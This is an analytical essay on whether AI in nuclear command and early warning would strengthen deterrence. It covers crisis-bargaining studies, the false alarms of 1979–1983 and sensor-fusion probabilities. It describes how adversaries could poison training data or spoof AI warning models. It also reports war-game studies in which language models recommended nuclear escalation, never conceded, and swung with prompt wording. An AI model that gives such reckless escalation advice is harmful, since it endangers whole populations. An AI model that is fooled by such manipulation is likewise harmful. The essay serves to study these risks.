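People use "enhancement" for at least three different changes to nuclear command. One is making communications more resilient, which the deterrence argument supports most strongly because it raises the chance that an order arrives even if the attacker strikes first. Much of this work involves spare links, protected aircraft and older kinds of engineering, but AI can help in supporting roles, such as detecting intruders or predicting which equipment will break. Resilient communications also give a president less reason to hurry, since the option to retaliate will still exist an hour later.

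The case for faster analysis of warning data is weaker. Faster analysis helps most if the president has to decide before missiles land, and a president who can rely on submarines and the communication links to them can wait. The saved minutes would still be useful for checking whether an alarm is real or for moving the president to safety. At the CSIS debate, Scharre accepted that gaining time is a good aim but worried that an algorithm's forecast would add noise if leaders did not know whether to trust it. A rival considering aggression may not care much about the saved minutes, since they make little difference to its chance of escaping retaliation.

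The argument alone gives little support to automated response. An automatic system is meant to remove an attacker's hope of preventing retaliation by killing the leadership. Sturdier communications links and clear rules about who takes over if the president dies also reduce that hope, and they leave the decision to people. Someone could therefore accept everything Lowther and McGiffin write about the gap and still reject automated response as part of the remedy.

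### Do states with an advantage take more risks?

Researchers have tested the last step in the argument, that an advantage makes states bolder, more than the other steps. Nearly all the tests compare nuclear arsenals, since no data set records the quality of command networks. They can show whether a large and visible advantage in weapons has this effect. An advantage in software, which rivals can hardly see, would presumably have a smaller one.

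According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, the balance of nuclear forces hardly matters once neither side can escape devastating retaliation. Scholars in what Kyungwon Suh calls the nuclear competition school disagree. They argue that a state with a favourable balance expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore push harder in a crisis.

The second theory can be put in simple terms. Suppose that a state values a disputed prize at *v* and would lose *c* in a nuclear war. If it stands firm, it either wins the prize or, with probability *r*, ends up in the war. Standing firm is then better than conceding as long as

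(1 − *r*) × *v* > *r* × *c*, which is the same as *r* < *v*/(*v* + *c*)

If *v* is 1 and *c* is 99, the state will accept a risk of up to 1%. An advantage that halves the state's losses raises that limit to almost 2%, while one that cuts them by a tenth raises it only to 1.1%. Both theories are consistent with this formula, but they differ on how far any realistic advantage can reduce *c*.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested the competition theory statistically. His data cover 52 crisis dyads, each one nuclear-armed state facing another, from 20 crises. He measured superiority by the size of the arsenals and recorded which states achieved their basic goals. States with larger arsenals did so more often. This is the best statistical support for the view that the nuclear balance matters, but 20 crises is a small sample, and the dyads within a crisis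 are not independent because one state's victory is usually another's defeat.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*. They studied more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened force if it refused. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann reason that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them would harm the attacker so much that the target doubts the threat.

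*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a book review published by the Arms Control Association, reports 210 threats, of which only 10 were successful threats by nuclear-armed states. The 210 include threats made by states without nuclear weapons and threats made before 1945, so nuclear-armed states' success rate was not 5%. The useful finding is that their success rate was lower than that of other states.

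The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig compared nuclear-armed states with one another and counted any crisis goal, including keeping what a state already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states with and without the bomb, and only when they demanded a change. Lowther and McGiffin worry that Russia or China will seize something and use nuclear threats to deter the United States from intervening, a situation that neither study quite covers. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, note this possibility in passing: a state can use nuclear threats to neutralise an opponent's nuclear weapons and then feel freer to use its conventional forces.

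Critics have questioned how reliable either set of results is. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, revisited Kroenig's question and, as their title suggests, put more emphasis on whether a state's weapons would survive an attack than on which side has more. Logan repeated two prominent studies and found that the results depended on how he measured the nuclear balance. He also used archives and interviews to show that American and Soviet leaders judged the balance in "inconsistent, asymmetric, and subjective ways". Warhead counts may therefore differ from the balance that leaders had in mind during a crisis.

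Selection also skews the record of crises. Leaders who expect to lose a confrontation often avoid it, so the record leaves out many of the cases in which an advantage had the most effect. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate have neglected this. If states can drop out as a crisis develops, those that remain will be fairly evenly matched in commitment and capability. Comparing their arsenals will then do little to predict who wins, even if the balance of forces decided who entered the crisis.

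Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, therefore looked at an earlier stage, when a state decides whether to start a nuclear crisis. If an unfavourable balance discourages states, they should start fewer crises against stronger opponents. Suh collected new data on strategic nuclear forces and found that a state with a superior arsenal was no less likely to face a crisis started by a nuclear-armed opponent. The finding held when Suh measured the balance in other ways. This is the closest test of whether regaining an American lead would restrain Russia and China, and the result suggests that it would not. However, nuclear crises are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

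Suh has also examined whether having nuclear weapons at all makes states more aggressive. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reported in 2015 that the statistical evidence was mixed, with nuclear-armed states more likely to start some kinds of conflict. Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, found that the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden states depended heavily on including every possible pair of states and pooling them all in one regression. If the effect of getting the bomb is this hard to measure, researchers are unlikely to detect the effect of slightly better command software.

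One study, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), does find a large effect, though it complicates the argument for enhancement. It compared pairs of nuclear-armed states when the nuclear balance between them was stable and when it was unstable. Militarised disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to war, were 950% more likely when the balance was stable, probably because governments feel freer to quarrel when they think the quarrel will not go nuclear.

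A 950% increase means 10.5 times as many disputes, so the overall risk of nuclear war would fall only if each dispute were more than 90% less likely to go nuclear. That may well be so, because most militarised disputes are minor and a stable balance removes the main reason to strike first. But the finding fits poorly with the claim that a one-sided gap makes rivals bolder. If a gap in command made the balance less stable, Trager's result would suggest fewer disputes, each more dangerous.

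Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald argue in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that studies have found large, small and no effects of nuclear weapons because crises work in different ways. They classify crises by how strong the incentive is to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. Nuclear superiority may help in only some kinds of crisis. AI could affect both the incentive to strike first and leaders' control over escalation, so average effects in past crises may be a poor guide to its impact.

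Russia's behaviour since 2022 is the most recent test. Perkovich (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that nuclear risk became more prominent than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine and faced a devastating loss around Kherson in September and October 2022. He also finds that many attempts to manipulate other governments through nuclear fear fail. The invasion fits the idea that a nuclear arsenal can shield aggression. But the danger peaked when Russia was losing on the battlefield. Its arsenal was about as large that autumn as it had been in the spring, so setbacks explain the timing better than a growing advantage does.

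### What if the rival feels behind?

At the CSIS debate, Christopher Andrews of the National Defense University asked how adversaries would react if the United States brought more AI into NC3. He suggested they might conclude that they were losing the race. Mineiro agreed that there was room for "real consternation" if each side guessed how the other made decisions. She pointed out that Russia and China had invested heavily in AI themselves. Their investment is a reason to doubt that American restraint would stop them, but it doesn't show that American progress would make them more careful.

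The Soviet Union in the early 1980s is the best-known case of a nuclear power that feared it was falling behind. In 1981 the KGB, its intelligence and security service, began an operation called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. KGB officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike, including lights on late in government offices and changes in blood collection. Moscow treated their reports as evidence, but Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers reported alarming signs even if they did not believe them, because Moscow had asked for them.

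Much of what is publicly known about the operation's analysis comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a review completed in 1990 by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House. The US government declassified the review in 2015. It describes a KGB computer model that compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The model fixed the American score at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and thought 70 highly desirable, while a score of 40 would mean dangerous inferiority. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

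Because the model fixed the American score at 100, American growth alone could lower the Soviet score. If the Soviet score was 54 and American power grew by a fifth, the Soviet score would fall to 45 without any change in the Soviet Union. The single number also hid thousands of human judgements about what to count and how to weight it. The model was not AI in the modern sense, but a present-day version could have the same weakness and would produce scores faster and perhaps more persuasively.

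The fear had some basis. The United States was preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, within minutes of Soviet territory. Ford's account of the special unit shows that American officials were also exploring how to disrupt Soviet command. Soviet leaders had reason to wonder whether they could order retaliation, the same worry Lowther and McGiffin have about an American president.

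In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet military responded with unusual precautions, including putting some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. A 1990 review concluded that the United States might inadvertently have placed relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". American commanders had not understood how the exercise might look from Moscow. It could have led to inadvertent escalation, with both governments believing they were acting defensively.

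How close the episode came to war is still disputed. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The historian Simon Miles also argued in 2020 that they never believed an attack was about to happen and that later accounts exaggerated the scare. There is better evidence for the KGB's collection effort and computer model than for any intention to act on them. A low score did not lead to a Soviet attack, and the Soviet Union's score of 45 was still above the level that the KGB considered dangerous inferiority.

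Later evidence gives less support to American beliefs about Soviet boldness. John Hines compared those beliefs with what Soviet officials said afterwards in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). In a related study for the Pentagon that year, he and two colleagues concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far nuclear weapons deterred the Soviet leadership. The officials may have described themselves as more cautious than they were. Supporters of the emboldening argument can also point out that Moscow intervened in Angola and Afghanistan after catching up with the United States in nuclear forces. Neither intervention brought American and Soviet troops close to a direct clash, which is roughly what Trager's finding would predict.

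The evidence suggests that confident and frightened rivals are dangerous in different ways. A confident rival may start more disputes, especially if it thinks its arsenal will keep others from interfering. There is only weak statistical evidence that a lead over other nuclear powers produces this confidence. A rival that fears losing its ability to retaliate has more reason to trust a false warning or to fire early in a crisis. The reasoning behind this second danger is good, but the evidence is one disputed episode, so it is also far from proven. It would be much more serious, because a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war directly, while most disputes end without one.

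The United States can make its own orders harder to block without threatening anyone else's weapons. That should make a confident rival less hopeful without giving a frightened one much more to fear. AI that helps to find Russian or Chinese missiles or to break into their command networks would be much more likely to alarm them. Even purely protective measures could cause some trouble if the other side tracks an index of overall power, as the KGB did. On such an index, a more reliable American radio link would count as a loss for China, even though it puts no Chinese missile at risk.

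## Would AI give leaders more reliable warning of an attack?

A government that fears losing its weapons is more likely to believe a false warning, so the frequency of false warnings matters. AI could make them rarer by identifying more accurately what a sensor has detected and checking whether readings from different sensors are consistent. But it could also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because software that combines all the readings into one assessment can carry a single mistake through the whole system.

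Missile warning crews often deal with doubtful readings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators to the Armed Services Committee (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), records 3,703 routine conferences among American command posts between January 1979 and June 1980. Each followed a harmless physical event or a change to the sensors. Crews held another 147 conferences, about one every four days, to assess detections that might have been threats to North America. The satellites recognise a missile by comparing its heat with that of earlier launches, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same.

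A better classifier would sort these readings more accurately, so crews could have fewer false alarms without missing more launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. Agahi also suggests that AI could monitor the sensors for odd patterns that point to a broken instrument.

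Data fusion checks whether separate readings could come from the same object. A satellite's view of a launch gives a rough starting point and direction, which software can use to predict when and where the missile should cross a radar's field of view. The two readings support each other if the radar detects the missile there, but if it detects nothing, one of them is probably wrong.

These improvements could save a little time. In Blair's timeline, warning teams take about three minutes to report, and software could shorten that, but it cannot help a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon.

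### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and three other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) gives the usual explanation, that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, the simulation somehow reached the live displays, and nobody could reproduce the failure.

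Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists says NORAD reached that conclusion after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles.

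A faulty 46-cent chip in a NORAD communications computer caused the false alarms of June 1980. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos. On 3 June the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, saw warnings of two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes it ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

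Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong because no satellite or radar had reported a launch, the command posts were seeing different numbers, and the pattern made no sense as an attack. But 32 minutes passed before they ended the formal conference, slightly longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia. The fault returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and caused a 17-minute alert. Engineers had added a software check to catch a repeat, but Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that it failed to identify the error immediately (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980).

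On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real. He reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars then detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile plumes. Petrov's account of his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, which are weaker evidence than the official American papers on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

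Investigators disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) were more worried. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) states that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, since commanders moved aircraft quickly but never came close to deciding to launch missiles.

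### Which of these alarms could AI have prevented?

Better classification might have prevented the 1983 alarm, because the satellites had misclassified a real physical effect. It might also have helped on 3 October 1979, when an American radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, was phoned about the warning at four in the morning and wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

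A classifier would not have helped with the faulty chip, which corrupted the message after NORAD's computers had analysed the sensor data correctly. Software that looks for unusual patterns might have noticed the sudden jumps in the number of missiles. But NORAD addressed the problem with simpler changes. It added error checks, changed the format of its line-test message and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other command posts, which it had no way of seeing before June 1980.

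The false alarm of November 1979 would have been the hardest for AI to catch. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulation that caused it for a real attack, because a realistic simulation includes everything the sensors would report. Recognizing the error required evidence from outside that data. The argument is convincing if the AI system gets its data from the computer that the simulation has entered. But an AI system with its own connections to the satellites and radars would have had the same evidence as the radar crews that no missiles were coming. Where an AI system gets its data may therefore matter as much as how well it interprets the data.

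Some of the most useful evidence about a warning comes from outside the sensors. In March 1980, test data entered the warning system as real data on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the second day, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. The test team recognised the error quickly because everyone involved had received 72 hours' notice of the test and was connected to a shared voice line. An AI system could make the same judgement only if someone had given it the test schedule.

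### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Engineers can train software to recognise a missile launch because there have been many weapons tests and space launches. The records cover thousands of these and other harmless events, but no nuclear missile attacks. A model can therefore learn a great deal from them about what a false alarm looks like, but it has to learn what an attack looks like from other sources.

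Simulations can make up for the lack of data on real attacks, but a model trained on them learns what its designers think an attack will look like, so it may miss one that the enemy has planned differently. If a simulation is fed into the live system by mistake, the model may also be very confident that it is a real attack, because it learned to recognise attacks from simulations. People share part of this weakness. In 1983, Petrov correctly judged a warning of five missiles to be false because he believed an attack would be massive, but that belief would have misled him if the United States had really begun with five missiles.

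A new type of missile or an unusual flight path could also make a system less accurate without lowering its reported confidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), an account of a workshop with 30 specialists, lists difficulty with inputs unlike the training data among AI's known weaknesses.

Testing would take too long to show that a warning system is reliable enough, because the errors that matter most should be extremely rare. If false alarms occur at random at a constant rate, *T* years without one rule out a rate above roughly 3/*T* a year with 95% confidence. Five years without a false alarm would therefore still be consistent with an average of one about every 20 months. Showing from experience alone that false alarms happen less than once in 1,000 years on average would take about 3,000 years without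 one.

Recognising a launch is also easier than deciding what it means. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. From its early track, one of them could have been heading for Alaska, Canada or the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that officers ended the alert after five minutes, once they knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

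Better tracking software might have narrowed the possible landing area sooner, but judging why a government has fired a missile is a different kind of task. Lin thinks AI is better suited to tasks where people can check the answer against known facts, and sees judging intent as inherently risky. Agahi notes that whether a launch is a threat depends on political and military context that the software may not have.

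### How much does a second sensor add?

American warning systems use both infrared satellites and radar because different things cause false alarms in each. Sunlight reflecting off clouds can look like a burning engine to a satellite, but it gives radar no moving object to track. Radar can mistake a falling rocket body for an attack, but because the rocket's engine has stopped, a satellite would not detect it burning.

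Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack after an alarm by comparing how often real attacks and errors would produce that alarm. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, that each sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and that the first sensor gives one false alarm a year, or a 0.27% chance on any day. After one alarm, the probability that the attack is real is approximately

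(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.0027) ≈ 0.04%

An alarm is far more likely to be false than real, even though the sensor detects nearly every attack, because attacks are so rare. If a second sensor also reports an attack, the probability that the attack is real depends on how often the second sensor would repeat the first one's mistake, and on the prior, which is the probability of an attack before the alarm. The right-hand column shows a crisis in which the prior is one in 1,000 a day.

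| Evidence | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor alone | 0.04% | 27% |
| Both sensors; the second repeats a mistake once in 1,000 times | 26% | 99.7% |
| Both sensors; the second repeats a mistake half the time | 0.07% | 42% |

On an ordinary day, even when two largely independent sensors both report an attack, a false alarm is more likely than a real attack. Wright notes that some officers doubted the November 1979 warning from the start because tensions with the Soviet Union were low. In a crisis, the same two alarms would make an attack almost certain if the sensors' errors were nearly independent, but a false alarm would still be more likely if the sensors often shared errors. In that second case the chance of an attack would be 42%, but a president who heard only that "two systems confirm the attack" could think it was nearly certain.

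The example's false-alarm rate is low by the standards of 1980, when NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year. The crisis figures may still be too high, because governments move forces and fire test missiles when relations are tense, and this can produce more confusing readings. A system that requires both sensors to agree would also miss about 2% of attacks, and the president would have to wait for the second sensor.

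### Would several algorithms cancel one another's mistakes?

A possible safeguard against false alarms is to run several algorithms built in different ways and raise the alarm only if they all agree. If each algorithm misreads one harmless event in 100, three algorithms will all misread the same event one time in a million, and five will do so one time in ten billion. These figures assume that the algorithms' mistakes are independent.

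The calculation fails if the algorithms can share a cause of error. Suppose that in one event in 1,000 the incoming data falsely show an attack, for example because a simulation has entered the live system. All three algorithms will then be wrong together about once in 1,000 events, and adding more algorithms will barely change this. Algorithms with completely different code can also share training simulations or their designers' assumptions about how an attack would begin.

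A better classifier can make the whole system worse if it removes a separate check. In the Bayes example, the first sensor gives one false alarm a year and the second repeats one in 1,000 of these, so the two are wrong together about once in 1,000 years. Suppose engineers send both sensors' data through a single, better model. The first sensor's false alarms fall to one every ten years, but the second sensor now repeats half of them, so the two are wrong together about once every 20 years.

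Independence also has practical drawbacks. After the June 1980 alarms, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, according to the Department of Defense. The backup avoided the faulty part but lacked some of the displays officers used to assess an attack in detail. Officers had recognized that the alarms were false partly because some command posts received certain satellite and radar data directly, as well as through NORAD. Combining the data into a single picture would be safer if officers could still see the separate readings.

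### What if an enemy feeds the system false information?

Accidental errors can follow a pattern that engineers learn to expect, but an enemy who wanted to deceive a warning system would look for conditions in which it failed. The enemy might try to hide a real attack, fake one, or cause so many false alarms that officers stopped trusting their equipment. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews who handled the June errors well could also have handled a real attack that followed misleading data.

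Machine learning adds other weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists warns that changes to input data too small for people to notice can fool AI systems, and that tampering with training data can cause systematic mistakes. Shanahan worries that the effects of such manipulation could spread from one AI model to another. He also thinks that fabricated recordings of leaders or targeted disinformation could distort the wider signs that officers use to judge whether an attack is likely. Officers would then think an attack more likely before any missile sensor had detected anything.

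Using both heat sensors and radar makes deception harder, because an attacker has to produce false readings on each that agree in time and place. If one AI model combines the readings, however, an attacker could defeat both kinds of sensor by corrupting that model or the data reaching it. In November 1979, an internal error made false data inside the warning network appear at every major command post, but this is weak evidence that an outsider could have put the data there.

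### Would leaders get the minutes that AI saves?

Satellites had earlier extended the warning of an attack to between 25 and 30 minutes. This gave presidents more time to wait for evidence, but it also made launch under attack more practical. The National Security Archive reports Blair's view that adopting this option weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress or had already taken place.

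AI could have a similar effect. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that faster analysis would encourage quicker decisions and speed up a conflict, leaving leaders with less time than before. People's tendency to trust a machine's output would add to the pressure to decide quickly. To save more time, a government might consider automating the decision to launch.

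Faster warning can also speed up the protective steps that come before any decision about missiles. In June 1980, the Strategic Air Command had good reason to prepare its bombers quickly, because bombers on the ground would be easy targets. But the other side may see these preparations. After the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American false alarm could trigger a Soviet one, an official could not rule it out. If both countries use fast software to watch each other, the precautions one takes after a false alarm could give the other real evidence of a coming attack.

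A change of procedure reduced this danger in 1980. According to the military talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), the Strategic Air Command would no longer raise its alert until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors. Faster software would suit this rule because commanders could get confirmation sooner and still have time to protect the bombers.

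Changes that don't involve AI could also give a president more time. Wright would remove launch under attack from American war plans, since submarines could still retaliate. Lin notes that giving up missiles in silos would make false warnings less dangerous because there would be no need to launch those missiles early. Both changes have strategic drawbacks and opponents, but they could remove the deadline for retaliation, while faster analysis of satellite data might save two or three minutes. The Federation of American Scientists found that the United States had no agreed way to compare AI with such alternatives.

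## Would AI advisers make leaders more cautious in a crisis?

Even after confirming that a warning is genuine, leaders have to guess how the other government will react to each possible response. Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation proposes in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the Pentagon use language models to help. He would give a model profiles of Chinese leaders, along with information on their likely aims, each side's forces and how much each side has at stake. Planners could then ask how China might respond to a particular American strike.

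Peters illustrates the idea with invented figures for a conventional attack that destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan. The model might estimate a 68% chance that China would attack American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons, a 20% chance that it would do nothing, a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. A planner who had thought of the strike as purely conventional would see a 12% risk of nuclear retaliation and might decide against it.

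In Peters's scheme the model is only one input, and people still choose the targets. He argues that if models can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. But that would be very hard to establish. To rule out a 12% risk with 95% confidence, planners would need to observe 24 similar strikes without a nuclear reply, and the United States has never carried out such a strike against a nuclear-armed China. They could test a model on lesser crises, but success there would not show that it could predict nuclear use.

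The AI Frontiers article argues that political leaders would never follow a machine's nuclear advice against their own judgement, because they rarely lack self-confidence. Voters would object too, since according to the article only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time".

This is a good reason to doubt that a president would hand over the decision, but advice can influence people who still make up their own minds. Shanahan warned that leaders may not know a machine helped write what they are reading. AI Frontiers also notes that leaders under time pressure tend to stick with the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them. A model that produced a well-written list of options within a minute could supply the first ideas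 leaders hear.

### What does the 95% figure count?

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, produced the best-known evidence on how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. He told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

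In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Developers have since released newer models.

On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional war to strategic nuclear war. Payne scored these actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a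 more extreme one.

Peters writes that AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulated conflicts, while AI Frontiers says the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The figure is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side reached a score of 450, which Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Only a small share of the models' choices were at or above that level. One of Payne's tables lists 28 such choices after which play continued. Even if both players had also made one on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11%.

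The label is also too simple, because two of the actions above 450 are threats to destroy cities, not attacks, and Payne's totals include moves that the accident rule made more extreme. He also reports that in 95% of games both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the 95% figure for signalling in its headline and for tactical use in its text. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75% of games and does not explain the difference.

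Some of Payne's other results are at least as worrying. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with a deadline. A model reached strategic nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 to that level.

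### How much do the rules of the game matter?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring did not count civilian deaths. A model that was behind as a deadline approached would lose unless it escalated.

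Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that the model's enemy might launch within hours and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A cautious adviser would question such a briefing, and in one game Claude did. It wrote in its reasoning that the intelligence was of only moderate confidence, and its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions.

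The tournament can't show that models are more warlike than people, because no people played. A blog post by skyresearch, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, makes this objection and contrasts the tournament with a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024). In that study, AI models and 214 national security experts played the same game, a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The study found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected their choices.

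Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested another set of older models. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each of five models ran eight simulated countries through a 14-day crisis that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The countries chose from 27 actions. The team's own summary, published by Stanford HAI as *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and that, in rare cases, they used nuclear weapons.

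In a much larger test published in August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied which country the model was advising and how they framed the danger, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

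In these scenarios, between 8% and 23% of each model's answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often (1.9% of its answers), but it also had the highest share of answers that did not escalate (58%). Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models also chose nuclear options more often when the prompt said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

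*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested a much starker choice. Nine models advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons, so launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians and told each model that its leaders expected it to win. When the two countries were evenly placed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

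GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so its results show how much depends on the set-up:

| Experiment | What the model faced | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options and no prize for winning | At most 1.9% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long contest for territory | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same kind of contest, with a last chance to win | 8 of 8 games |
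| Touchent | Certain victory with no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Payne's count covers whole games and includes some threats, while the other two count single answers. But the range is far too wide for differences in counting to explain. An estimate of how likely GPT-5.2 is to recommend a nuclear strike means little unless it specifies what the model has been told and how it can win.

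Small changes in wording can matter as much as the rules. In a version of Touchent's scenario where Claude's side was already winning, Claude launched in 40% of English runs. When the prompt also told it to reason only in English, the rate rose to 93%. A staff officer who added a similar instruction to a real request would have no reason to expect it to change the advice.

Touchent presented the task as a board game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. An officer using a commercial model in a real crisis might therefore get a refusal rather than the kind of advice models gave in the game. A version adapted for military use could respond differently from both.

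These experiments can show that a model is inconsistent, or that a deadline can turn its cautious advice into reckless advice. A military could use them as stress tests to reject a model before deploying it at a headquarters, but not to estimate the probability that a government using the model would start a nuclear war.

### Can a model predict what an opponent will do?

Payne's games also provide some evidence on forecasting, the job Peters has in mind, because the models had to predict each other's moves. Between 51% and 66% of their predictions were within 50 points of the actual move. That margin is generous at the lower end of the scale, where a formal protest scores 3 and a border incursion scores 50. A model that predicted a protest would still count as accurate if its opponent launched a border incursion.

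The serious errors were less common but more important. Between 6% and 11% of predictions were at least 200 points too low. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint from its opponents and Gemini too little, while Claude's errors roughly cancelled out.

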